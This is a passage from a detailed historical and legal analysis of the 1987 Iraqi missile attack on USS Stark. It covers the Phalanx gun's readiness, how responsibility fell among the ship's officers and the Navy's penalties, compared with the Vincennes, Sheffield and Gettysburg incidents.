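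The acceptable *r* also depends on the size of the losses. An Iraqi fighter usually carried one pilot, while Stark had about 200 people on board. If only lives counted, wrongly shooting down a fighter would have been much less bad than a hit on the ship, and the acceptable *r* would be higher. A commander would also have had to consider the damage to relations with Iraq and the chance that the aircraft was not a fighter at all. The last column of the table is for someone who gives these dangers a lot of weight.

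The hardest quantity to estimate is *r*, because it depends on where the aircraft goes. If a harmless aircraft had passed 4 miles away, as the operations specialist predicted at 21:02, it would have stayed outside the 2 miles at which the gun opens fire, and *r* would have been close to zero. But a harmless pilot who turned and flew low over the ship might well have met all the gun's criteria. The turn at 21:05 raised both the chance of an attack and the chance of a wrongful shootdown. If we treated automatic mode as a single, irreversible choice, *r* might have been well above 0.125 after the turn, and Brindel's objection would still have been strong.

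The choice was reversible, though. At 21:05 the aircraft was 32.5 miles away and approaching at about five miles a minute, so it would have needed about six minutes to come within two miles. The first missile hit after about four minutes. The watch could have put the gun in automatic mode when the aircraft turned, then called the pilot to identify him. If he proved harmless, they could have gone back to manual mode before he came within range. Automatic mode would have posed almost no danger to him in those first few minutes, and the released findings mention no other aircraft near the ship.

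This solution also needs an operator at the panel who knows which target to spare, so that he can stop the gun from engaging it in automatic mode.

We can compare manual mode with the other two settings in the same way. In manual mode, the gun fires only when ordered, so switching from standby to manual adds almost nothing to *r*, but it raises *q* from zero to whatever an operator can achieve in the few seconds available. Even if the chance of attack is as low as 1 in 331, manual mode is better than standby unless keeping the gun searching has some other serious drawback. Wear on the gun and strain on its operator matter over weeks of patrol, but hardly matter for an hour while an aircraft on an attack profile is approaching.

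Automatic mode improves on manual most when nobody is at the panel. Suppose an operator at the panel would stop the attack 40 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent in automatic mode. With *p* at 0.2 and equal losses, switching to automatic would be justified only if it raised the risk of a wrongful shootdown by no more than 0.025. If nobody is at the panel, manual mode stops nothing, and the acceptable increase is 0.125. The case for automatic mode was therefore strongest when the operator was away. But the danger was also greatest then, because nobody was there to hold the gun's fire, so it was better to find another operator.

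### When the duty arose

Before 14 May, Brindel had no duty to keep the gun in automatic mode on patrol. The chance of attack was low, friendly aircraft were common, and his worry about low-flying aircraft was reasonable. Standby may also have been acceptable in quiet periods, if the watch could change the mode quickly and knew when to.

After the briefing on 16 May, the commanding officer needed to turn this general caution into instructions. He knew that Iraqi flights were coming further south and that his superiors were concerned about indiscriminate attack. At the least, he had to make sure the watch understood which grade of readiness he had set and what it meant for the gun, and the confusion between White and Yellow shows that they did not.

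By about 20:45 the commanding officer had a more definite duty. He knew that an aircraft was flying an attack profile towards Stark, and ten minutes later he asked why his crew could not see it on radar. A careful commanding officer would then have checked that someone was at the Phalanx panel and that the gun was in manual mode. Both steps were part of his responsibility to take protective measures, and neither would have conflicted with the rules on hostile intent or endangered a friendly pilot.

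The case for automatic mode became strong only at about 21:05, when Brindel was in his cabin and knew nothing of the radar contact, the lock-on or the turn. He cannot have had a duty to order a change because of facts nobody had told him. But he could have foreseen that he might be absent, because commanding officers on patrol have to sleep and work elsewhere. He could have told Moncrief beforehand to put the gun in automatic mode if an aircraft locked on and turned towards the ship, and to take it out again if the pilot identified himself. Such an order would have kept the gun from firing at passing aircraft on ordinary days and spared Moncrief from having to work out the policy himself in the last four minutes.

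## Assigning responsibility and choosing the penalty

The released findings contain no order from Brindel or anyone else to bring the gun out of standby. Several people could have given one. To divide the responsibility among them, we need to know whose post made him accountable for the gun and who was personally at fault.

The Navy Regulations of 1973, then in force, made a commanding officer's responsibility for his ship "absolute" unless a competent authority relieved him of it or the regulations provided otherwise. He could delegate authority to his officers, but he remained responsible for the safety and efficiency of the whole command. Brindel was therefore accountable for the unattended Phalanx panel even though he did not know the operator had left.

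Accountability of this kind doesn't require proof of fault. It can justify removing a commanding officer, because the Navy has to be able to trust whoever is in charge of a ship. Punishing the officer also requires culpability. If a sailor had secretly disconnected the gun a minute before the attack, Brindel would still have had to answer for it, but punishing him would have been unfair. To show culpability, we have to identify what a careful officer would have done differently in the same post with the same knowledge.

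### The people who could have readied the gun

Brindel had authority over every weapon on the ship. He knew about the attack profile and the gun's failed tests, but not about the radar contact, the lock-on or the turn. His best defence is that he had certified Moncrief for this job and told him to watch this particular aircraft. A commanding officer has to sleep, so he must sometimes leave his watch officers in charge.

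Going to his cabin was one of Brindel's lesser faults, because he could have reached the weapons consoles very soon after a call. The compartment numbers in the damage survey show that his cabin and the combat information center were on the same deck, one below the bridge. According to the U.S. Navy's Sharp report, an officer leaving the center at about the time of the first hit saw Brindel coming out of his cabin. He was more at fault for leaving without an answer to his own question about the radar and for not giving the watch a fixed range at which to call him.

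The confusion over the state of alert also counts against Brindel. Moncrief, the ensign and an operations specialist all believed that the ship was in Condition III White. If three people on the same watch made the same mistake, an order for Yellow probably never reached them, and Brindel should have made sure that it did. But the only evidence Sharp cited that Brindel believed the ship was in Yellow was Brindel's own testimony, and he had an obvious interest in saying he had set the higher level. If he never ordered Yellow, the watch was right about the alert level and the fault is more clearly his.

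Brindel was more careful about damage control, which means fighting fire and flooding. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Was Ready* (1988), sailors on the ship had to qualify in it to be promoted. The whole crew, including the commanding officer, went through a practice trainer shortly before the deployment. Sharp found 34 sets of breathing apparatus on board, when the allowance was 18. The crew was ready for a fire because its officers had set a standard and tested people against it. There is no sign of a similar effort in air defence, where the gun was overdue for calibration and the officers disagreed about the state of alert.

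Moncrief had less authority than Brindel, the commanding officer, but much more information. He knew about the lock-on and the predicted track five minutes before he tried to call Brindel, and he could have ordered the gun into manual mode without asking anyone. His reasons for treating the aircraft as friendly are a good defence for not shooting, but they don't explain why he waited to call Brindel, who had asked him to watch it. Calling him carried no risk of a diplomatic incident.

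Moncrief is the most directly at fault for the gun's setting, because he was directing the ship's weapons and Sharp named him in the finding about the setting. Nobody had told him that the operator had left the panel, so he may have thought that someone was there. If so, he had reason to think that a single order would get the gun ready, but he did not give it.

Lieutenant Commander Raymond Gajan, the executive officer, spent about five minutes in the room before the first hit. He had written authority to take over from Moncrief and was supposed to do so if he judged it necessary. According to Sharp's summary, Gajan saw nothing wrong with the watch's response because he had not informed himself about the situation. That is a poor defence, because he had to know the situation to judge whether to take over. But according to the Los Angeles Times, he had only recently joined the ship. He was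 at fault for not asking about the aircraft, but there is no evidence that he knew the gun was in standby.

The ensign, the fourth party to Sharp's investigation, could not work his weapons console while supervising the room. Whoever approved the watch list is partly at fault for giving him both jobs. But the ensign had been on duty for more than an hour and could have told Moncrief that he could not do both while an aircraft was approaching.

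The Phalanx operator could also have told Moncrief or the ensign that he was leaving. But he had asked the senior technician on watch, and it would be harsh to expect much more from a junior sailor. The technician should have found a replacement, because the crew in the combat information center could hear Coontz reporting an Iraqi aircraft on an attack profile. Sharp also named the technician in the finding about the gun. Neither man was a party to the investigation, and the reports of the penalties do not mention them or the ensign.

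### What the inquiry blamed

On 15 October 1987 the Navy released a declassified version of Sharp's report. According to Time, it described a "total collapse" of the ship's fighting capabilities and a "cascade of failures". The U.S. Naval Institute article on the attack quotes the unclassified text, in which Sharp gave his opinion that Brindel "failed to provide combat-oriented leadership" and that the anti-air warfare readiness of the team in the combat information center "had disintegrated".

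These opinions support blaming Brindel for more than his absence in the last ten minutes. If readiness had disintegrated, it must once have been better, and a commanding officer has more opportunity than anyone else to notice and correct a decline. Sharp's description of readiness as having disintegrated also suggests that he thought the whole team had failed, although he named individuals in his findings.

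Sharp does not blame the Phalanx setting itself in any of his published opinions. He came closest in his finding that neither Moncrief nor the technician brought the gun to manual mode, but whether they should have done so is a matter for his opinions. The Navy blacked out about 40 numbered paragraphs of those opinions in 2018, and one of them may deal with the gun. In the published material, the gun's setting is one item in a general failure of readiness.

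### From the inquiry to the punishment

Sharp's report went up the chain of command, while the disciplinary case went to Admiral Frank Kelso, who commanded the Atlantic Fleet, which included Stark. The dates below come from the U.S. Navy's release of the Sharp report and from contemporary news reports.

| Date in 1987 | Step |
|---|---|
| 19 May | General Crist appoints Sharp |
| 12 June | Sharp sends his report to Crist |
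| 19 June | Crist signs the first endorsement, and the Defense Department announces the removal of Brindel, Moncrief and Gajan |
| 22 June | Admiral Crowe asks Admiral Trost to review the report and take any action he thinks appropriate |
| 24 June | Trost writes to Kelso |
| 23 July | Trost signs his endorsement |
| 27 July | Kelso punishes Brindel and Moncrief at an admiral's mast, and another admiral punishes Gajan |
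| 3 September | Crowe approves the report as modified by the earlier endorsements |
| 14 September | Secretary Weinberger approves the procedures followed and returns the report to the Navy |
| 15 October | The Navy releases the declassified version |

According to Time, the Defense Department attributed the officers' removal on 19 June to a "lack of confidence in their performance". That reason is based on accountability rather than a finding of guilt, since a commander can lose confidence in officers without proving that they committed an offence.

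*Kelso to decide Stark officers' fate* (Stars and Stripes, 1987) reports that Sharp's inquiry had gone further, recommending courts-martial for Brindel and Moncrief and nonjudicial punishment for Gajan, whom an official described as less directly responsible. Kelso did not have to follow these recommendations, and his superiors had told him that civilian authorities would not intervene. The Navy declined to disclose the recommendations to avoid prejudging the officers or pressuring him.

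Kelso settled the officers' cases before Crowe and Weinberger had finished reviewing the report. This may have been reasonable, since their endorsements covered matters ranging from equipment to medals, and waiting for them would have delayed the cases until September. But the public learned of the penalties in July and could not read the findings behind them until October.

### Dereliction of duty and the gun's setting

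The Uniform Code of Military Justice is the criminal law of the American armed forces, and its Article 92 covers dereliction of duty. Under the Manual for Courts-Martial of 1984, a prosecutor had to prove three elements beyond reasonable doubt:

- The accused had certain duties.
- He knew of those duties, or reasonably should have known of them.
- He failed to perform them, either wilfully or through neglect or culpable inefficiency.

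Neglect meant taking less care than a reasonably prudent person would have taken in the same circumstances. Culpable inefficiency was inefficiency without a reasonable excuse. An officer who honestly tried but lacked the ability was inept rather than derelict. Moncrief might have missed the aircraft's turn through lack of skill, but he needed no special skill to call Brindel or ask who was at the Phalanx panel.

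The prosecutor did not have to prove that the failure caused any harm, so the gun's wiring fault and blind zone would not have been a defence to the charge, though they might have affected the sentence. The table applies the three elements only to the gun's setting.

| Person | Duty concerning the gun | Knowledge of the duty | Evidence of neglect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brindel | To protect the ship and make sure the watch knew what readiness he wanted; no released order fixed a setting | Strong, because he described manual mode as the normal setting | Fairly strong for failing to check; weak for the last minutes, when he lacked the facts |
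| Moncrief | To direct the ship's weapons | Strong, because he was a qualified tactical action officer | Strong after the lock-on, unless his orders for White allowed standby |
| Gajan | To take over if he judged it necessary | Strong, because the authority was in writing | Moderate for asking nothing; weak for the setting itself |
| Senior technician | Probably to keep the panel manned and the gun in the ordered mode | Probable | Moderate, because he sent nobody to replace the operator |
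| Phalanx operator | To stay at his post or have permission to leave | Probable | Weak, because he had permission |

The first element, the existence of a duty, would have been the hardest to prove. Under the manual, a duty could come from a regulation, an order, a standard procedure or a custom of the service. Under the force's rules, commanders had to protect their ships, but a defence lawyer would have asked which rule required manual or automatic mode at 21:05 on 17 May.

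Other officers' practice might have helped the prosecutor. The U.S. Naval Institute published replies by serving officers to a December 1987 article on the surface fleet's readiness. Commander Robinson Harris, who commanded a destroyer, wrote that many commanding officers had prepared detailed battle orders, including the ranges at which to engage targets. Captain Mike Miller, who commanded a destroyer squadron, wrote that standard doctrines for the combat systems of each ship class already existed but were still being refined.

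Practices like these would be good evidence that a careful commanding officer settled such questions in advance, but not that he had to choose a particular Phalanx mode. If Stark had no battle orders covering the gun, Brindel was at fault for not issuing them. If its orders required manual mode, the case against Moncrief and the technician would be much stronger.

The Navy used a broader charge. *Stark's captain says probes should have checked others* (Black, 1987) reports the basic charge as negligence in the performance of official duties. The Los Angeles Times described it as dereliction of duty relating to the readiness of the ship. Under such a broad charge, a prosecutor could also have relied on the empty consoles, the unarmed chaff and the late radio warning. The late warning would have been the easiest failure to prove, because the force's rules expressly required a warning. A conviction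 would not have established whether leaving the gun in standby was an offence in itself.

### The admiral's mast and the penalties

An admiral's mast is one step short of a court-martial. Black writes that a senior officer reviews evidence of misconduct or negligence and can order a temporary loss of pay, a suspension from duty, or a letter of reprimand or admonition. Brindel and Moncrief did not appear before Kelso in person, as was their right. Each accepted accountability in writing for the ship's lack of readiness and for "inadequacy of measures taken to protect Stark".

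Kelso gave both men letters of reprimand. An unnamed Navy officer told Black that such a letter ends an officer's career. Brindel applied to retire. He had been a captain only since January and needed three years in that rank to retire as one, so he left with a commander's pension. Moncrief resigned after about eight years of service and gave up any chance of a pension.

By Black's figures, Brindel would receive about $24,734 a year, about $7,000 less than the $31,764 he would have received if the Navy had let him serve long enough to retire as a captain. The Los Angeles Times put his loss at about $100,000 over his expected lifetime. He was only 43 and would lose that much in 14 years, so the newspaper's figure is either too low or allows for interest.

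Gajan's case went to Rear Admiral David Bennett, deputy commander of the Atlantic Fleet's surface force. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Brindel Quoted*, Bennett gave him a letter of admonition, a lesser penalty, for dereliction of duty. Gajan could stay in the service, but the Navy removed him from his post on Stark for cause and assigned him to a destroyer squadron.

Kelso gave several reasons for avoiding a trial:

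- The attack was unprovoked and indiscriminate, and it came from a source that the Navy did not expect to be hostile.
- Brindel and Moncrief had made heroic efforts to save the ship and prevent further deaths.
- Long trials would increase the grief of the victims' families and the stress on the crew.
- A court-martial was unlikely to uncover new facts.

The first is only a partial excuse, because the force's staff had warned Stark's leaders about the kind of attack Kelso called "indiscriminate".

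There is good evidence that the officers showed courage after the attack. Brindel decided to treat the fire as a major conflagration and took charge from the bridge, while Gajan directed the firefighting further aft. When the ship's list reached 16 degrees, Gajan had sailors cut holes above the main deck to let the water out. Sharp found that the firefighting itself caused no deaths or serious injuries. This courage is a fair reason for a lighter penalty, but it has no bearing on whether the officers had been negligent before the attack.

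Concern for the families was a humane reason to avoid a trial, but it would make a poor general rule, because the argument would become stronger the more people died in an incident. It also assumed that the families preferred no trial, though some may have wanted one.

Kelso may have been right, in his fourth reason, that the Navy would learn little more, since Sharp had questioned the officers under formal procedures and Kelso had the classified report. But the public had much more to learn, including what the ship's orders required for the gun.

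The penalties seriously harmed the officers' careers but were light compared with what a court could have imposed. The usual maximum for negligent dereliction was three months' confinement and the loss of two-thirds of an officer's pay for those months. A general court-martial, the most serious of the three kinds, could also dismiss an officer for any offence, and a dismissed officer normally loses his pension.

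Brindel therefore had a strong reason to accept the mast even if he thought he was innocent. If he would have kept a captain's pension unless a court dismissed him, then on pension alone the mast was the better choice if he thought the chance of dismissal was above about 22 per cent. That figure is the $7,030 a year he gave up by accepting the mast, divided by the annual captain's pension of $31,764. The real threshold was probably lower, because a captain's pension was far from certain even after an acquittal. His written acceptance is good evidence that he accepted accountability, but only weak evidence that he believed himself culpable.

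Overall, the penalties seem proportionate. Brindel had more power to prevent the failure and Moncrief had more of the facts, so it was reasonable to give them the same letter. Gajan had less time and information, and his lighter penalty reflects that. Nothing published suggests that any of them deliberately neglected the ship's defence, which would have been a much stronger reason for prison.

Captain David Clark, another of the officers who replied in the U.S. Naval Institute's collection, thought the outcome was almost inevitable. He wrote that Brindel knew when he took command that he would suffer the consequences of anything that went wrong. In Clark's view, blaming a few officers preserved faith in the system and its equipment, and their careers were a small sacrifice for that. This explains why a navy might want strict accountability, but it is a dangerous reason for finding someone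 culpable, because if the equipment or the guidance had been at fault, blaming the officers would have hidden a problem that could kill other crews.

Clark also believed that Brindel would have lost his career if he had shot the aircraft down before it fired. The later decision on the officers of USS Vincennes makes that less certain. Trainor (1988) read that decision as a sign that the Pentagon would bend the rules of accountability in the Gulf.

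### What a trial could have settled

A court-martial would have had to decide what duties each officer had, because a duty is the first element of the offence. The prosecutor would have needed the ship's written orders for the gun, or witnesses to the normal practice. Defence lawyers could have questioned the watch about White and Yellow and asked the technician how long the gun had been in standby. They could also have tried to call Middle East Force officers to explain the guidance they had given. Much of this evidence was classified, so a court might have heard it in private, but its verdict would still have been a ruling on the officers' duties.

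A trial for dereliction might not have settled whether a ready gun could have saved the crew, since that was not an element of the offence. A civil suit offered a better opportunity to settle the question. The Supreme Court's 1950 decision in Feres v. United States largely prevents families from suing the government over deaths in military service, but they could still sue the companies that made the ship's weapons.

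In one of these cases, *Zuckerbraun v. General Dynamics Corp*, a plaintiff alleged that the ship's missile defence system failed because its makers were negligent. The Second Circuit appeals court upheld the dismissal of the suit (Winter, 1991). The government had invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence that would harm national security, and the plaintiff could not make even a basic case without that evidence. The court said the government had warned of "grave damage" if potential enemies learned the weaknesses of the ship's weapons.

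A second suit ended the same way. According to the Fifth Circuit's opinion in *Lawrence Bareford v. General Dynamics Corporation*, government lawyers privately gave the trial judge the unabridged report of Sharp's Navy investigation, and he then dismissed the case because a trial would have required disclosing classified information. He therefore had whatever the report contained about the Phalanx, but he never had to rule on whether the gun, its makers or the crew had failed.

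### The complaint about superiors

On the day of the mast, Brindel told the San Diego Union that the investigation "didn't go high enough". He said he was disappointed that the military had blamed him without examining his superiors' actions. He gave few details beyond a complaint about the engine trial the crew had run on the evening of the attack. According to the Los Angeles Times, he said the Atlantic Fleet allowed such trials in the Gulf but the Pacific Fleet did not, and he would like the Atlantic Fleet to stop.

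This was a reasonable criticism of the Atlantic Fleet, whose commander, Admiral Kelso, punished Brindel. But Brindel also said that he and Gajan had not been totally immersed in the trial, and the trial had ended before Stark's radar detected the aircraft. It may explain why the crew was less attentive earlier in the evening, but it does not explain what the watch did in the last ten minutes.

The way the Navy organised the investigation gives Brindel's wider complaint more weight. Crist headed the command that Stark was serving under, but he also appointed Sharp, received his report and wrote the first endorsement. Sharp could therefore criticise Crist's arrangements only in a report addressed to Crist. This does not show that Sharp held back, but an investigator from outside that chain of command would have been better placed to judge those arrangements.

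At about 20:58, Rear Admiral Bernsen's staff on the flagship asked every ship in the force for data on the "current Iraqi ship attack profile", so they already knew what kind of flight it was. Yet the released findings record no instruction from them to warn the pilot or prepare Stark's weapons. The staff may not have known about the lock-on, and Stark's officers were responsible for their own ship. Even so, the staff could have prompted Stark's watch to act, and it would be useful to investigate why they did not.

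In his endorsement, Crist said that he would soon act on three of Sharp's recommendations himself and that the Middle East Force would carry out another periodically. The Navy blacked out the content of all four. They suggest that Sharp wanted changes above the level of the ship, but they don't show that he found anyone at that level at fault.

Miller made the broader claim that military and civilian leaders had put Stark in an impossible position without adequate support or guidance, and had not had to answer for it. Lieutenant J. K. Kuhn, a reserve officer who had served in the Gulf, disagreed. He found the rules of engagement clear and wrote that ships there had to treat every unknown aircraft as hostile until they had determined its intentions. His description is stricter than the released rules, but they did require a prompt request for identification. Stark's position was difficult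 but not impossible, because the destroyer Coontz had dealt with a similar approach by an aircraft three days earlier.

Harry Summers, writing in the Los Angeles Times (1987), blamed the commander of the Seventh Fleet in Japan for letting one aircraft carrier leave before its replacement arrived. He argued that this deprived the Middle East Force of essential air cover. Fighters might have intercepted the Iraqi aircraft, but Stark's watch did not fail for lack of information about it. Summers also misidentified who was responsible for the force, since Bernsen answered to Crist.

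Brindel and Moncrief would be no less culpable for what they neglected if Bernsen, Crist or Kelso shared the fault. Several people can each be fully responsible for the same failure, as when two lifeguards both ignore the same swimmer. Weak guidance from above would reduce Moncrief's fault only where he had relied on it, for example in treating the aircraft as friendly.

The separate review Trost mentioned in his endorsement was about which chain-of-command structure would best control the force's ships. The reviewers might therefore have recommended a better structure without considering whether Bernsen or Crist had done anything wrong.

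The Navy has not published any results that can be traced to Trost's review. The Secretary of the Navy convened a panel after the attack, but according to *Stark Was Ready* it studied technical matters and made recommendations about firefighting and ship design. Later that summer, the Pentagon placed its Gulf forces under a new Joint Task Force Middle East, but the growing tanker escort operation was enough to explain the change, and no known document links it to the review. No published account of the case reports a penalty for any officer senior to Brindel.

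## Comparing the outcome with the Vincennes shootdown and other cases

On 3 July 1988, less than a year after Admiral Kelso reprimanded Brindel and Moncrief, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the southern Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The Defense Department found no culpable conduct on the ship and withdrew the only censure. Stark's officers had lost their careers after their ship failed to fire at an attacker. If the Navy judged the two crews by different standards, later commanders could reasonably conclude that firing by mistake would put their careers at less risk than failing to fire.

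People ordered the shot on Vincennes, so the comparison with Stark is between firing and not firing. It does not show what happens when a crew leaves a gun in automatic mode.

### How Vincennes came to fire

Captain Will Rogers commanded Vincennes, which carried Aegis, a radar and computer system that can track many targets at once. The fullest account of the shootdown is the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, which uses Greenwich Mean Time.

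At 06:43 Vincennes and a frigate opened fire on Iranian small boats, some of which had earlier shot at a helicopter from Vincennes. Four minutes later Flight 655 took off for Dubai, 27 minutes late, from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. Vincennes's radar picked it up 47 nautical miles away, heading towards the ship.

At about 06:50 a sailor read an identification code that Iranian F-14 fighters used, and the crew labelled the airliner an F-14, although it was sending only a civilian code. According to Fogarty, the sailor had left his equipment set on the airport for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on, so he could have picked up the code from a military aircraft on the ground.

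At 06:51, with the aircraft 28 miles away, the crew of Vincennes told the task force commander that they intended to fire at 20 miles. He agreed but told them to warn the aircraft first. They sent nine warnings on two distress frequencies, by Fogarty's count. The airliner's pilot did not answer, probably because he was busy climbing and talking to air traffic controllers. One officer told Rogers that it might be a commercial aircraft. Rogers held his fire when the aircraft reached 20 miles, because his crew had detected no radar signals from it.

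By then one of the ship's two main guns had jammed. To keep the other pointed at the boats, the ship turned hard at 30 knots, which threw books and loose equipment around the combat information center. In the last 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers decided to fire, a sailor reported that the aircraft was descending, but the ship's recordings show that it climbed the whole way. Rogers turned the firing key at 06:54:05, and two missiles hit the airliner 38 seconds later, 8 miles from the ship and at 13,500 feet.

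Under Rogers's standing orders, only he and the tactical action officer could release weapons. The officer at the air defence console had to press his buttons several times before the system accepted his commands. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on what the ship's computers showed. The shootdown is therefore a poor argument against automation. It doesn't make a good case for automation either, because although the computers had the right altitude and the right code, nobody knows what an automatic firing program would have done about an unidentified aircraft flying straight at the ship.

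The state of Vincennes's two Phalanx guns is more directly relevant to Stark. One had broken down, and the crew had reported it. The other was in automatic mode with "hold fire" on, which presumably kept it from shooting until someone lifted the hold. The airliner never came near the gun's range, so neither Phalanx played any part. But the setting shows that a crew could have the gun in automatic mode and still require a person's decision before it fired at a passing aircraft. Vincennes was in a battle at the time, so this is not evidence of how ships set the gun on an ordinary patrol.

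### How the two investigations reasoned

General Crist appointed the investigators for both the Stark and Vincennes incidents, and Fogarty, who investigated the Vincennes shootdown, was a member of his staff. Crist and then Admiral Crowe endorsed both reports.

Fogarty concluded that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had and that nobody in the Navy had been negligent. Crist agreed about Rogers but was more critical of the officer who advised him on air threats, who had passed on reports of a descent as fact. Crist wrote in his endorsement, included in the Department of Defense report, that a glance at the officer's display would have shown the aircraft climbing. He thought the officer's last report might have been pivotal.

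Crist gave one officer an administrative censure, a mild, non-punitive measure. The name is blacked out, but it was probably the same man. An earlier Department of Defense release contains Crowe's reasons for opposing the censure. Crowe did not think the officer's performance was culpable. He also argued that a non-punitive letter is supposed to be private and not affect an officer's prospects, which was hardly possible after so much publicity. On 19 August, Secretary of Defense Frank Carlucci told Crist to withdraw the censure. Rogers stayed in the Navy until 1991.

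Crowe accepted that the crew had made mistakes but wrote that errors did not necessarily suggest culpability. He thought Rogers "did what his nation expected of him" in defending the ship. He emphasised that Rogers was already fighting the boats and had less than five minutes to decide what to do about an unidentified aircraft that had come from a military airfield, was closing on him and was not answering. Crowe also thought a commanding officer must be able to rely on his crew, because nobody can check every report during a fight. He placed the main responsibility on Iran for starting the fight and letting an airliner fly into it.

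Crowe disagreed with Crist and thought the false report of a descent was unlikely to have been decisive. He argued that even without the F-14 label, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile" and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. If Crowe was right, the default label may have been the most important mistake. Crist himself ordered a correction to the task force's instruction to label every aircraft from Iran "unknown assumed enemy".

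The released record contains no explanation of Crowe's view of how Stark's officers behaved, so it is fairer to compare his reasons for clearing Vincennes's officers with Kelso's reasons for reprimanding Stark's.

### The rules after Stark

According to Crowe's endorsement, commanders in the Gulf received revised rules of engagement after the attack on Stark that clarified their authority to act on hostile intent. Their superiors stressed that they did not have to wait to be shot at, and that they had an "unambiguous responsibility" to protect their ships and crews. In September 1987 the United States also reissued a notice asking pilots to monitor the distress frequencies and warning that aircraft that did not identify themselves, or that flew in a threatening way, could be at risk from American defensive measures.

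The rules of engagement changed mostly in emphasis after the attack on Stark. Stark's rules already allowed a commander to fire first and made him responsible for protecting the ship. Vincennes's rules still required a ship to identify an aircraft positively before declaring it hostile, unless the aircraft showed hostile intent or committed a hostile act.

The Vincennes report also fills a gap in the evidence about Stark. It lists the steps a ship should take if an aircraft ignores radio warnings, most of which the Navy blacked out of the Sharp report:

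- lock on with a fire control radar;
- turn the ship so that its weapons have a clear line of fire;
- fire flares;
- flash signal lights or searchlights;
- point the guns;
- fire warning shots.

These steps come from a Middle East Force order whose number suggests that it dates from 1985. The order and Stark's rules contain the same sentence about not absorbing a first attack, so the steps were probably in force on Stark too. If so, turning the ship and locking on were already standard responses when Stark was attacked, and the crew needed time to work through them. This strengthens the case that Moncrief should have allowed the first radio call at 21:03.

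A supplement to the same order, dated September 1986, is more favourable to Stark's officers. It called a terrorist or suicide attack the most serious threat, probably by a craft that behaved normally until the last moment. It rated an open attack by Iranian or Iraqi military aircraft as less likely, though still serious. This gives some support to Brindel's complaint that the investigation should have looked higher in the chain of command. It doesn't excuse the watch, because the briefings in the week before the attack dealt specifically with Iraqi aircraft.

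By the summer of 1988, American ships were routinely challenging aircraft. Fogarty counted 150 challenges between 2 June and 2 July, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. He gave no figure for the months before the attack on Stark, so we cannot tell how much of this was new.

### Whether Stark influenced the decision to fire

The day after the shootdown, Brindel told a reporter that the attack on his ship had "probably contributed to part of the decision process" on Vincennes, according to Time. He knew the pressures on a commander in the Gulf, but he had a reason to defend his own restraint and no direct knowledge of what Rogers was thinking.

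Fogarty's opinions are better evidence. He listed "the Stark incident" among the 16 things on which Rogers mainly based his decision, and elsewhere he included the thought of Stark among the human factors at work. Crowe added that every ship arriving in the Gulf received a briefing on the force's past experience.

But the findings of fact separately list 16 indicators that Rogers recalled using, and Stark is not among them. He recalled the move of F-14s to Bandar Abbas, warnings about the 4 July weekend, the unanswered calls, the reported descent, and flights by Iranian fighters during a battle with American ships on 18 April 1988. These all concerned Iran, whereas an Iraqi pilot had attacked Stark. Fogarty may have relied on testimony that he left out of the list, or he may have assumed that any commander in the Gulf would have Stark in mind.

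The attack on Stark clearly changed the rules and the notice to pilots, so it affected the setting in which Rogers made his decision. The memory of the 37 dead sailors may also have made him less willing to wait, and Fogarty apparently thought it did. It is much less certain that Rogers feared being penalised like Brindel. A reporter suggested this in the same story, but neither Fogarty nor Crowe mentioned the penalties.

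Rogers's conduct is weak evidence against this last possibility, because a captain who cared only about avoiding Brindel's fate would have had little reason to let the aircraft come from 20 miles to about 10 before firing. The crew of the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, operated under the same rules and surely knew about Stark, but an officer there judged the aircraft to be no threat and turned his attention elsewhere. That also complicates the story, though Sides was not fighting anyone and the aircraft was not heading for it.

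To prove that Stark influenced Rogers's decision, we would need his full testimony and a record of what his instructors told him about Stark before he sailed. To show that it was decisive, we would also need a reason to think he would have held fire without it. Records of how other captains dealt with similar aircraft before and after May 1987 would help, especially if they let us separate the effect of Stark from that of the mines and battles of spring 1988. For now, it is reasonable to think that Stark influenced Rogers through the rules, but it is only a guess that fear of punishment influenced him.

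### Sheffield and Gettysburg

Two cases are too few to show what leads a navy to punish its officers, so it helps to consider one more ship that did not defend itself and one more that fired at the wrong target.

The attack on the British destroyer HMS Sheffield closely resembles the attack on Stark. An Argentine aircraft hit Sheffield with an Exocet on 4 May 1982, during the Falklands War, killing 20 people and injuring 26. *Revealed* (Cobain, 2017) describes the board of inquiry's full report, which the British government kept secret for 35 years. The anti-air warfare officer was having coffee in the wardroom, and his assistant had gone to the toilet. A nearby ship detected the aircraft and passed on a warning, but the officer on watch did not react. Nobody called the captain or fired chaff, and some of the weapons were unloaded and unmanned.

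According to UK Defence Journal's *Peace and the Royal Navy*, the Sheffield board thought that quick, correct reactions might have foiled the attack. The House Armed Services Committee reached a similar conclusion about Stark. Sheffield had no gun like the Phalanx, so the British case concerns a general neglect of defences rather than a failure to enable automatic ones. The board also concluded that the missile's warhead had not exploded, and the U.S. Naval Institute later repeated this, but Cobain reports that a Ministry of Defence reassessment published in 2015 concluded that it had.

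The board found the watch officer and the anti-air warfare officer negligent. Admiral John Fieldhouse, the navy's commander-in-chief, accepted that there was evidence of negligence but ruled out courts-martial or any other formal action. One of the two men later became a captain. When a member of Parliament asked about a court-martial of Sheffield's captain, a minister replied that there had been "no need or intention" to hold one, according to Hansard (1982), the official record of Parliament. In 2001 another member was still asking what discipline the inquiry had recommended and who had decided against it (Hansard, 2001).

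In December 2024, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg made the opposite mistake to Stark's. It fired two missiles at American F/A-18 fighters returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One shot down a fighter, whose two airmen ejected and survived, and the other narrowly missed a second fighter. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the downed aircraft for a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Accounts date the incident to either 21 or 22 December because it happened shortly before midnight Greenwich time.

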